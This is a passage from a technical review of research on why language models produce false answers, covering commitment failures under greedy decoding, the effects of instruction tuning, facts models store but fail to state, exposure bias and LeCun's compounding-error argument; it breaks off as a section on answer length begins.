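They measured this at the commitment step, the token that fixes the content of the answer. For short answers from instruction-tuned models, they took this to be the first token. They called a wrong answer a commitment failure if P_mass was at least 0.2.

In one example, the right answer was St Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115. These add up to 0.490, and Yeom and colleagues put the full total at 0.501. But greedy decoding chose "Mos", the start of "Moscow", because it was the most probable single token at 0.312. Adding up the probabilities of the different wordings first would have led to the right answer. Beam search might still have chosen the wrong one, because it also compares individual texts. If "Mos" and "Saint" each had only one possible continuation,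 the answer beginning with "Mos" would still be more probable, at 0.312 to 0.244.

Across the nine instruction-tuned models, between 16 and 47 per cent of the wrong answers reached the threshold. The table shows six of them.

| Instruction-tuned model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with P_mass of at least 0.2 | Of these, wrong first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8.3% | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 |
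| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.4% | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.4% | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.8% | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8% | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.7% | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 |

Larger models made fewer errors overall, but both the number and the share of their errors that reached the threshold were higher. The share also rose with size at thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models know more but also fail more often on what they know. They treat the probability of an answer's first token as the probability of the whole answer, which is doubtful for most of the errors they counted.

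### Right first token, wrong answer

In about 80 per cent of the commitment failures, greedy decoding chose a correct first token and went wrong afterwards. If the answer is "Adam Smith" and the model writes "Adam Levine", P_mass counts all the probability on "Adam" towards the correct answer, though most of it may lead to "Levine". Suppose "Adam" has a probability of 0.9, and the model then gives "Levine" 0.95 and "Smith" 0.05. P_mass is at least 0.9, but the probability of "Adam Smith" is only 0.045. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that P_mass cannot distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one that begins with the same token.

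Their figures for Qwen3.5-9B suggest that the problem is large. In their breakdown of error rates, 262 of its 667 commitment failures had a P_mass of at least 0.8. With so little probability left for other tokens, greedy decoding must nearly always have picked a right first token in these cases. The error came later, and P_mass doesn't measure the probability of the right ending. The cathedral example is open to the same doubt, since "Saint" could also begin Saint Isaac's Cathedral, and "C" could begin many other names.

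In the two largest instruction-tuned models, the second token also matched an accepted name in 77 and 83 per cent of the errors that began with a right token. Yeom and colleagues give the example of "George Washington Carver" where the right answer was George Washington. They found almost no uncertainty about the second token in such cases and infer that the whole wrong phrase was already fixed. But "Washington" is right for both men, and the error occurs when the model adds "Carver" instead of stopping. They did not measure the uncertainty at that point.

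The example also raises a question about the scoring, because "George Washington Carver" contains the accepted name "George Washington" and so should have counted as correct. "New York Yankees" in place of "New York Mets" would correctly count as wrong. The scoring also counts correct answers as wrong if they use unlisted names. This is a particular concern for errors that start with two right tokens, and it could account for some of the increase with model size.

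Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) filtered out this kind of scoring mistake in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They discarded 10 to 45 per cent of the apparent errors in their experiments because the response was, for example, a synonym, a close spelling or the first word of the right answer. They made the filter deliberately strict, so it probably removed some real errors too. A manual check of a few hundred of Yeom and colleagues' cases would show how many were really wrong.

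Yeom and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-9B answer 500 questions in full sentences, but they describe the result in two incompatible ways. In the main text, they report an average P_mass of 0.77 for wrong answers and 0.92 for correct ones at the token where the model named its answer. In an appendix, they report that P_mass for wrong answers was near zero throughout.

### Wrong first token

The cleaner evidence comes from the commitment failures in which greedy decoding picked a wrong first token, as it did with "Mos", and passed over tokens that could have begun the right answer. These failures make up between 3 and 10 per cent of all wrong answers from the instruction-tuned models.

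To find out why, Yeom and colleagues compared 128 of these errors in Qwen3.5-9B with 840 correct answers that also had a P_mass of at least 0.2. The most probable right token averaged 0.26 in the errors and 0.78 in the correct answers. They say support for the right answer was equal in the two groups and attribute the difference to splitting. But their appendix gives an average P_mass of about 0.26 for the errors and 0.79 for the correct answers, so the model put less probability on the right answer when it got the question wrong. Some difference was also inevitable, because greedy decoding picks a right first token only when that token is the most probable one.

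Hardly any splitting remained in the largest instruction-tuned models. In 82 per cent of Qwen2.5-72B's wrong-first-token errors, a single token held at least 95 per cent of P_mass. The wrong token typically had 1.65 times the probability of all the right ones combined, so adding up the probabilities of different wordings could not have corrected the typical error.

Yeom and colleagues tried a rule of this kind, which grouped the 50 most probable first tokens and chose the group with the highest total probability. It corrected 1.8 per cent of the wrong-first-token errors in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and 2.4 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B, or about two and four questions out of 3,000. In the base versions it corrected 6.7 and 5.7 per cent. Splitting matters more in small base models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the right tokens together were more probable than the wrong one in about half of these errors.

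Grouping complete answers would be more reliable than grouping first tokens, because it would not count Adam Smith and Adam Levine as the same answer. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) describes a rule that generates several lines of reasoning, groups final answers with similar meanings, and adds up the confidence scores in each group. Even a perfect version of such a rule would give a wrong answer whenever that answer had the largest total.

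### What instruction tuning changes

If splitting explains so little, the more common problem is a wrong answer that the model strongly prefers. Yeom and colleagues argue that instruction tuning, and not size alone, strengthens this preference. They measured the average probability of the wrong token in errors where the first token was wrong. In instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.31 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.57 at 72 billion, and in instruction-tuned Llama models from 0.33 at one billion to 0.49 at 70 billion. In the base models, it stayed around 0.3 at every size.

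The large models offer the best comparison, since each instruction-tuned model has a base version of the same size. Their results at different thresholds fit the idea that tuning pushes probabilities towards the extremes:

| Share of wrong answers with P_mass of at least | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 56% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 54% | 47% | 37% |
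| Qwen2.5-72B, base | 55% | 42% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, instruction-tuned | 44% | 41% | 36% |

The base models have higher shares than the tuned models at 0.1 and lower shares at 0.4. The shares are similar at 0.2, so tuning did not produce many more commitment failures by the chosen definition.

Sharpening alone cannot make greedy decoding fail because, like a lower temperature, it leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. Tuning could create a new greedy error only by moving a wrong token ahead of the right one. It may do this on some questions, but the two large tuned models were more accurate overall than their base versions, by 7 points for Llama and 2 for Qwen. Sharpening does explain why a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer and why sampling again is less likely to produce a different one.

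The trend across model sizes is less certain than the comparison at 70 billion parameters and above. Yeom and colleagues used Qwen3.5 for the small models but the older Qwen2.5 for the largest. They also report running the small and mid-sized Qwen models at 4-bit precision in their description of the set-up, but at 16-bit precision in an appendix. 4-bit precision stores each weight as one of 16 levels and can distort the probabilities. The Llama models, which ran at 16 bits according to both descriptions, show the same trend, so precision is unlikely to explain all of it.

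Using another method, Simhi and colleagues found a similar effect of instruction tuning. In one test, they used questions that the models had previously answered correctly. About 20 per cent of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20 per cent of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

### Facts that models have but do not state

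A probability of 0.2 on a first token is weak evidence that a model knows an answer. Simhi and colleagues were stricter, keeping only questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts of the test described earlier. They then put each question in a different prompt and decoded greedily. One prompt began with a child asking for help with a school project. Another described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test and were better off guessing than leaving a question blank.

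Some of the answers were now wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured the model's certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In 10 to 40 per cent of the errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold. These high-certainty errors tended to occur on the same questions under both prompts. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on trivia questions, the overlap between the two prompts was 36 per cent by one measure, compared with 8 per cent for randomly chosen errors.

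These models clearly contained the facts, since a plain prompt produced the right answers. Simhi and colleagues used sampling only to measure uncertainty, so they did not test whether another decoding rule could produce those answers under the altered prompts. If a wrong first token has a probability of 0.9, sampling again will rarely avoid it, and a wider search will help only if the wrong token has no equally probable continuation.

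Gekhman and colleagues looked for knowledge that does not show up in a model's output probabilities. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, to judge from the model's internal activations whether a proposed answer was correct. They then calculated how often the probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one, and compared this with rankings based on the model's own probabilities. The probe did better for all three models, by an average of 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

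One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same designation, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked it first. On 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model had never produced it.

Ordinary decoding rules are unlikely to recover such answers, because their probability is close to zero. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose from 21.2 per cent under greedy decoding to 23.7 per cent. It reached 32.0 per cent only when they added the right answer to the list. Recognising a name on a list is easier than producing it, so the probe's success shows that the model holds some information about the fact, but not that the model could have stated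 it.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) studied the gap between storing and stating facts in much stronger models. It tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having stored a fact if, given the text that precedes the fact in the article, it could either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. It counted as knowing the fact only if it could also answer four questions without that text. Two asked for the fact directly, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two asked in reverse, such as who played their first gig at a certain club. In each case, more than half of the gradable answers from eight attempts had to be right.

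By this test, the strongest models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not reliably state 26 to 34 per cent without reasoning first. The gap between storage and recall was widest for obscure subjects. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-visited pages and could recall 63.3 per cent of those it had stored. For the most-visited pages, the figures were 99.5 and 84.6 per cent. The test included about 100 words of preceding text, which may sometimes have helped a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that could not be guessed.

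When models designed for reasoning wrote out their reasoning before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not state directly, and only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they had apparently not stored. Their answers became more consistent, so more varied guessing does not explain the improvement. This result passes the test with fixed weights, because the same model avoided the error when it generated its answer differently. But the improvement came from extra text that changed the probabilities of the answer tokens, not from a different choice among the original probabilities.

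Calderon and colleagues did not compare decoding rules, though the choice of rule could have affected their scores. They sampled every answer at temperature 1, so a model that gave the right answer three times out of eight and five different wrong ones would not count as knowing the fact. Taking the most frequent answer would have picked the right one, and greedy decoding might well have done so too. Rerunning the questions with greedy decoding would show how many failures came from sampling rather than from the model preferring a wrong answer.

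## Exposure bias: training on human text, generating from the model's own

A decoding rule chooses tokens using only the probabilities the model computes, and exposure bias may distort those probabilities when a model trained on human text continues its own text instead. Some blame this mismatch for fabrication, arguing that a model that wasn't trained to continue text containing its own mistakes will make more of them after the first.

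### Teacher forcing

During pretraining, a model predicts each token of a human text from the tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. Suppose the text reads "I took a long walk" and the model gives "short" the highest probability after "I took a". Training raises the probability of "long", and the model then predicts the next word from "I took a long" rather than "I took a short".

In use, there is no human text to return to. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that an early mistake could put a model in a situation it had never met in training, where further mistakes would follow. Later that year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave the problem its name. The argument goes as follows:

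1. In training, the model only continues human text, so it never practises continuing a text that contains its own errors.
2. In use, an error stays in the context and makes it unlike the training texts.
3. A model errs more often when the context is unlike its training texts.
4. So one error makes others more likely, and errors accumulate as the text grows.

Human texts also contain mistakes, so a context that contains an error isn't necessarily unfamiliar to the model. But most of the dispute is about how much more often a model errs in unfamiliar contexts, and whether it recovers.

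Bengio and colleagues proposed a remedy called scheduled sampling. For each token in training, the model randomly receives either the true previous token or one that it generated itself. True tokens are more likely early in training, and the model's own are more likely later. On image captions, this raised a score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. But inserting random tokens also raised it, to 29.2, so part of the benefit may have come from noise in general rather than from exposure to the model's own errors. Using only the model's own tokens throughout training lowered the score to 11.2.

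Ranzato and colleagues objected that scheduled sampling can train a model to produce the wrong word. If the model has written "I took a walk" where the human text has "I took a long walk", the fifth word in the human text is still "walk", so the model learns to write "I took a walk walk". They instead had the model generate whole texts and rewarded it for how closely the finished text matched a human one. This was an early use of reinforcement learning on a language model's own outputs. They started from a model trained by teacher forcing, because an untrained one would almost never write anything worth rewarding.

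### How one error could become many

The idea that errors accumulate draws on a calculation from imitation learning, in which machines learn to act by copying demonstrations. A car trained on recordings of good drivers may drift slightly towards the edge of the road, and the recordings contain no examples of steering back from there.

Suppose a model gets each token wrong with probability ε as long as everything before it is right, and that after the first error every later token is wrong too. Token number t is then right only if all of the first t tokens are right, which has a probability of (1 − ε)ᵗ. Its chance of being wrong is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, or roughly tε when tε is small. Adding this up over a text of T tokens gives the expected number of wrong tokens:

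ε + 2ε + 3ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2 ≈ εT²/2

If errors had no effect on later tokens, the expected number of wrong tokens would be εT. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 0.1, compared with about 5 when errors do affect later tokens.

The two models produce equally many flawless texts, however, because each has a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent, chance of getting through 100 tokens without an error. In the remaining 10 per cent of texts, the model without accumulation usually makes a single error, while the model with accumulation gets about half the tokens wrong. Accumulation also adds few errors to short answers. In a five-token answer, the expected number of wrong tokens is 0.015 with accumulation and 0.005 without.

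Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, apply the general version of this result to language models:

Tε ≤ total error ≤ T²ε

Here ε is the average error per token when the model continues human text. The upper limit is twice the figure in the worked example because the risk may be concentrated at the start. If the whole risk of 0.1 fell on the first of 100 tokens, an error there would spoil all 100, so the expected number of spoiled tokens would be 10.

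This is a worst case because it assumes that the model never recovers from an error. If an error spoiled ten tokens on average instead of all the rest, the expected number of wrong tokens would be about 10εT, or 1 in the example, and would grow in proportion to length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes how the theory accounts for recovery by measuring the most damage a single wrong step can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Where that damage is small, the learner can avoid quadratic growth by practising on its own runs while an expert shows what to do at each point, a method called DAgger.

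The calculation also assumes a first error without explaining it. When DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai's birthday as "03-07", it began the answer directly after a prompt that a person had written, with no earlier output of its own that could have caused the error. Exposure bias can at most explain what happens after a first error, so it explains little about errors in short answers.

### Measuring accumulation

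Arora and colleagues tested the prediction on the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and had it continue each one to a total length of up to 512 tokens. They used a GPT-2 model trained further on Wikipedia as an "oracle" to stand in for the human distribution. At each token they measured how far the model's probabilities were from the oracle's, once with human text as the context and once with the model's own. The excess error is the percentage by which the total distance on the model's own text exceeds what it would have been if errors did not accumulate.

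| Decoding rule | Excess error | Share of four-token sequences that are repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search, width 5 | 70% | 81% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.94 | 49% | 22% |
| Temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35% | 17% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |

A caption in the same paper gives an excess of over 70 per cent for greedy decoding. The excess grew with length, as the theory predicts. But an excess of 61 per cent means the total error was 1.6 times what it would have been without accumulation, compared with 512 times in the worst case for 512 tokens.

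Developers could easily have missed this growth because their standard measure, perplexity, uses human text as the context. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing from at each step. In this experiment, the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on human text, but only 0.40 with the error on the model's own text. GPT-2 had a respectable perplexity of 37.5 on the Wikipedia data, yet under greedy decoding it repeatedly wrote that the British and the Americans had broken a blockade on 23 December.

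Arora and colleagues suspected that accumulation also causes hallucinations, but they measured distance from another model, not falsehood. At temperature 1.2, the setting with the least excess error, the model still described General Grant's arrest at the "Battle of Camp Amish", a battle that never took place, and put Fort Laramie in Mississippi, though it is in Wyoming. Greedy decoding made fewer factual errors than nucleus sampling in Lee and colleagues' experiments with Wikipedia prompts but had more excess error in Arora and colleagues' results, so excess error is a poor guide to fabrication.

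The oracle is another weakness, because it had also learned from human text. GPT-2's stranger continuations were unfamiliar to it too, so its probabilities there may not resemble what a person would write. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports this problem in much newer models. When a large "teacher" model scored text by a smaller "student", its probabilities diverged more from those it gave on its own text as the sequence got longer.

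### Hallucinated translations

The closest link between exposure bias and hallucination comes from machine translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained models to translate medical texts from German into English, then tested them on medical texts and on texts from computing, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Annotators counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, given a line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth, one model wrote "Do not drive or use machines." The annotators found hallucinations in 1 or 2 per cent of the medical translations and 33 to 35 per cent of the others.

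Wang and Sennrich then trained the models further on their own output. They used minimum risk training, which samples several translations of a sentence (four in this case) and shifts probability towards those that best match a human translation. Hallucinations on the unfamiliar texts fell from 35 to 29 per cent in one version of the model and from 33 to 26 per cent in another.

To see why, they compared the probabilities the original model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the random sentence was about as probable. So once the model had started on the wrong sentence, the German text did little to correct it. This also explains why wider beam searches raised the hallucination rate, from 27 or 28 per cent with greedy decoding to between 37 and 39 per cent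 with a beam width of 50. A wider search is more likely to keep an unrelated opening until its probable continuation makes it the highest-scoring candidate.

These results support the claim that models rely too heavily on their own earlier words. But the change of subject had increased hallucinations more than fifteenfold, and training on the model's own output removed only about a fifth of them. The extra training also scored whole sentences, which may have helped by itself. These hallucinations are also failures of faithfulness to a source text, and a model that answers a question from memory has no source text to ignore, although it may ignore the question.

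### Models that recover

The direct test of exposure bias is to keep the weights fixed and replace the model's own opening with a human one. If conditioning on its own text makes the model write worse, the continuation should improve, and it should improve more when the opening is longer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran this test in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, using a model trained on Wikipedia articles. Each text began with 20 words from a real article, followed by 20 to 60 more from either the article or the model, and the model then wrote another 20.

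Human openings improved the continuations by about 1 per cent or less compared with the model's own openings, on automatic measures of quality and variety, with no clear increase for longer openings. Crowd workers also rated quality almost the same with 60-word openings, at 3.61 out of 5 after human text and 3.59 after the model's own. They rated how well the continuation fitted the opening at 3.93 and 3.80, and this gap was about the same at every length.

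He et al. also shuffled the words of the human-written openings, which produced gibberish far stranger than anything the model would write. The continuations' overlap scores fell by 6 to 10 per cent, but the effect shrank as the model kept writing. The researchers call this self-recovery and suspect that it prevents errors from accumulating.

The model recovers good prose. After a shuffled opening about Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer, it wrote that a Wing Commander WS Marais had replaced him in October 1942 and that the wing had then scored nine victories. After an opening of its own, it wrote that Headlam was chief flying instructor at "Moth City" and flew Japanese Zero fighters. Both passages are fluent and specific, and at least the second is surely invented, but He and colleagues' scores did not depend on whether a statement was true. Their result therefore counts against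 the view that text steadily deteriorates, but leaves open whether an early false statement makes later ones more likely.

Length may account for some of the disagreement with Arora and colleagues. If the excess error of 39 per cent at temperature 1 had built up evenly over 512 tokens, it would have been only about 5 per cent after the first 60. The choice of model matters too. The model used by He and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia, while Arora and colleagues compared an ordinary GPT-2 with one given extra training on Wikipedia. Like Wang and Sennrich's translation models, the ordinary GPT-2 was working on text less like its training data, where exposure bias seems to do more harm.

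### A failure of generalisation?

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, questions whether teacher forcing is to blame at all. By the product rule, the probability of a human text is the product of each token's probability given the human tokens before it, so maximising the probability of human texts requires training on human contexts. If training succeeded perfectly, the model would produce texts in the same proportions as people do, leaving no mismatch between its output and the training data to cause errors.

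Schmidt sees exposure bias as a failure to generalise well from limited training texts, judged by some standard other than the probability of human text. On this view, remedies such as scheduled sampling work, when they do, by making the model less dependent on the exact contexts it saw in training. This fits Bengio and colleagues' finding that random tokens gave part of the same benefit. It also places the cause of the errors in what the model learned rather than in generation.

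Later theory makes the argument more precise. Foster and colleagues studied learners that minimise the logarithmic loss, which is how developers pretrain language models. Suppose the true distribution is among the candidates that the learner can represent. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n

where D is a distance between the learner's distribution over whole texts and the true one, N is the number of candidates and n is the number of training texts. The length of the texts does not appear. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, spell out what follows for any score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a text with no false statements and 0 for the rest. The model's average score can fall short of the human average by at most D.

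This is compatible with the quadratic calculation because that calculation kept ε at 0.001 however long the text was. Longer training texts also provide more tokens to learn from. In the simplest case, where the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the theorem limits the chance of an error anywhere in the text. If that limit is 10 per cent, ε can be about 0.001 for texts of 100 tokens but only about 0.0001 for texts of 1,000. This only works if the learner uses the same weights at every position, as language models do.

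The guarantee is weaker for experts who vary their behaviour, as human writers do. If every step counts separately towards the score, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the length. A model can also meet the guarantee and state falsehoods, because it is compared with human writers, who make errors too. The comparison is averaged over all texts, so the model may still be wrong about a birthday that rarely appears.

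As predicted, performance in Foster and colleagues' experiments did not depend on sequence length for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. On the one language-like task, closing nested brackets in the right order, performance got worse as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, since longer sequences needed a more complex network.

Rohatgi and colleagues examined what happens when no candidate model can represent the true distribution exactly, as when a model of limited size has to represent all the text on the internet. In bad cases, next-token prediction produces a model whose D² exceeds the best possible by a factor proportional to the length of the text. If the best available model had a D² of 0.0001, training on texts of 1,000 tokens could produce one with a D² of around 0.1. They prove that no method that adds up a separate loss for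 each token can avoid such growth in every case, even if it trains on the learner's own output. Other methods could avoid it in principle, but the one they identify takes too much computation to use in practice.

So errors can accumulate if the model is too limited to match the text it imitates, but next-token prediction does not make this inevitable. The theorems concern worst cases and do not establish how large the effect is in any actual chatbot.

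### After reinforcement learning

Current chatbots no longer fit the argument's premise that models train only on human text. In the reinforcement-learning part of post-training, developers grade the model's own complete answers, so it is also trained on continuing its own text, including its mistakes. *GRAFT* (2026), a paper on training language models to plan the use of software tools, counts such reinforcement learning as a remedy for exposure bias, along with scheduled sampling, DAgger and on-policy distillation, in which a stronger teacher model corrects what a student model writes.

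The older mismatch still occurs when a small model learns by copying text from a larger one. Rohatgi and colleagues give a weak student copying a strong teacher as another example of a model too limited for what it imitates. *Backtracking When It Strays* examined a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had learned from the output of two larger models. The student's next-token probabilities differed between teacher-written contexts and those it had written itself, and the paper reports that errors accumulated rapidly in use. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) applied Arora and colleagues' measure to student models that handle both images and text and also found excess error. These measurements, too, compare probabilities and do not count false statements.

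Whether training a model on its own output makes it more truthful depends on how that output is graded. Wang and Sennrich's method scored translations against a human reference, so a translation about driving scored badly when the reference was about faith. If a grader rewarded confident, well-written answers without checking the facts, the model would train on many contexts containing its own fabrications but have no reason to avoid them. A clean test would post-train two copies of a model on the same questions with the same grader, one on its own answers and the other on a different model's answers. If exposure bias matters, the first copy should make fewer false statements, and the difference should be greatest late in long answers.

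Training a model to recover from its own mistakes also requires knowing what should come after each mistake, which is easy for some tasks. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) trains a search model for questions whose answers draw on several documents. Any wrong passage the model fetches stays in the query for every later step, but the full set of right passages is known in advance, so the software can always identify which ones are still missing. When a model writes a false birthday in the middle of a biography, the best continuation is to withdraw the claim. Published biographies contain few examples of that because biographers correct mistakes before publication, so a model will learn to do it only if post-training supplies examples or rewards the correction.

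## Whether errors multiply as a text grows longer

A longer text will usually contain more errors because it has more places for them, even if no error affects what comes later. It may also contain more because early errors cause later ones, as the exposure-bias argument predicts. The share of statements that are false helps distinguish these effects, whereas the number of errors rises under both. As a text grows longer, that share stays the same if the text only has more places for errors, but rises if errors cause further errors.

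### LeCun's formula

The best-known argument about length comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who was then at New York University and Meta. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, he showed a slide that read "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". An auto-regressive model generates each token from the ones before it. LeCun pictured all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers as a small part of the tree. If each token has a probability e of taking the text out of that part, then for an answer of n tokens

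P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the chance of error per token, e, is 0.001, a text of 1,000 tokens has a chance of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of being entirely correct. For 5,000 tokens, the chance is below 1 per cent. LeCun concluded that such models cannot be made factual and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The same formula can support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps H that a model can complete with a success rate s, if p is its accuracy on each step:

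H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Small gains in accuracy at each step can make much longer tasks possible. For example, raising the per-step accuracy p from 0.99 to 0.999 extends H, the task length at which the success rate is 50 per cent, from 69 steps to 693.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: every token carries the same risk of error, errors are independent, and the model never recovers. LeCun has acknowledged the independence assumption. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version of the slide that includes "assuming independence of errors", and in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* he calls independence "a very strong assumption".

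Fridman asked whether the many true statements in the training data might pull a model back towards the truth. LeCun replied that developers can train a model on perhaps 80 per cent of the questions people will ask, but that these are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. His reply gives a reason to expect errors on unfamiliar questions, but does not explain why a long answer should be less accurate than a short one.

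### Independence and recovery

LeCun's formula holds if the risk of error is the same at every token whenever all earlier tokens are correct. Errors need not be independent, because what happens after a first error cannot affect the chance of avoiding one. For the same reason, the models with and without error accumulation produced equally many flawless texts in the exposure-bias calculation.

Independence does matter if researchers estimate e by counting wrong tokens in finished texts. Suppose that texts of 1,000 tokens contain one wrong token on average. If errors occur independently, about 37 per cent of the texts have no errors. If errors come in runs of ten, there is only one run for every ten texts on average, and about 90 per cent of the texts have no errors. So for a given number of errors, when one error leads to another, more texts are flawless than the formula predicts, but the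 flawed texts contain many more errors.

Whether recovery matters depends on what counts as success. A biography with a false date is not entirely correct, even if every later sentence is true. But someone who asks a model to solve a maths problem mostly cares about the final answer, and the model can correct a mistake before reaching it. In a 2023 forum debate, *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs Are Doomed*, one participant argued that such corrections refute LeCun's argument. When a model reasons in writing, it can make a wrong estimate and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

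To test whether errors multiply as a text grows longer, Miranda proposes a simple model in which a text is either on or off track and can get back on track. If it goes off track with probability 0.001 per token and returns with probability 0.01, its chance of being on track levels off at 0.01/0.011, or about 91 per cent, however long the text gets. Miranda suggests checking whether this model or LeCun's better fits the success rates of real systems, especially those that use a program to check each step of a proof, but gives no results.

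Another participant in the forum debate defended LeCun's conclusion on different grounds, arguing that even slight differences between a model's probabilities and those of human writers multiply, so a long text by the model soon becomes one that people would almost never write. The model then faces unfamiliar contexts, which is the exposure-bias problem. A critic replied that an improbable text can still make sense. The defender conceded that models will probably stay grammatical at any length, because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct text, but predicted that they would have the most trouble with scientific papers, whose published versions rarely show how the authors recovered from mistakes.

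### How many tokens can go wrong

The assumption that every token is equally likely to be wrong is false. In the sentence "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942", a model is far more likely to get the date wrong than the word "on". If only 50 of a text's 1,000 tokens can go wrong, each with a probability of 0.001, the chance of a flawless text is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.95, compared with 0.37 if all 1,000 can go wrong.

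But this calculation also removes 95 per cent of the risk. If the text still contains one error on average, each of the 50 tokens must have an error risk of 0.02, and the chance of no errors is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. Concentrating the risk in a few tokens therefore makes almost no difference by itself. A long text is more likely to be free of errors than LeCun's formula predicts only if the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text.

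Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that it does. They divide a text of n tokens into k key tokens and the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They expect e_non, the error rate of the other tokens, to approach zero as the context grows. The result then depends on k. The table continues the example, with an error rate of 0.02 for each key token and zero for the others.

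| Growth in the number of key tokens | Key tokens in 4,000 | Chance that 1,000 tokens are flawless | Chance that 4,000 tokens are flawless |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 200 | 36% | 2% |
| With the square root of length | 100 | 36% | 13% |
| With the logarithm of length | 60 | 36% | 30% |
| None | 50 | 36% | 36% |

Arbuzov and colleagues cite measurements in which 5 to 10 per cent of tokens were key. In one, about 9 per cent of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. Such dependence is an imperfect guide to which tokens can make a statement false. A birth date in the first sentence of a biography has no distant context to depend on, yet a model can easily get it wrong. Also, if the share stayed at 9 per cent as a text grew, the text would belong in the first row of the table, where the chance of having no errors still falls exponentially with length.

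Slower growth is plausible for a long argument that depends on a few decisions, but less so for a biography, because a longer biography normally states more facts. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. They also say they inferred the growth patterns from supporting evidence rather than fitting them to data.

They also expect errors to cluster, because text after a wrong key token will tend to agree with it. LeCun's formula doesn't include this effect, so evidence of clustering would count against its account of long texts. But it wouldn't mean that a long text is more reliable once it has gone wrong.

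### Longer biographies, less accurate statements

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested whether longer answers are less accurate and why. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They requested lengths from 100 to 500 words and used greedy decoding.

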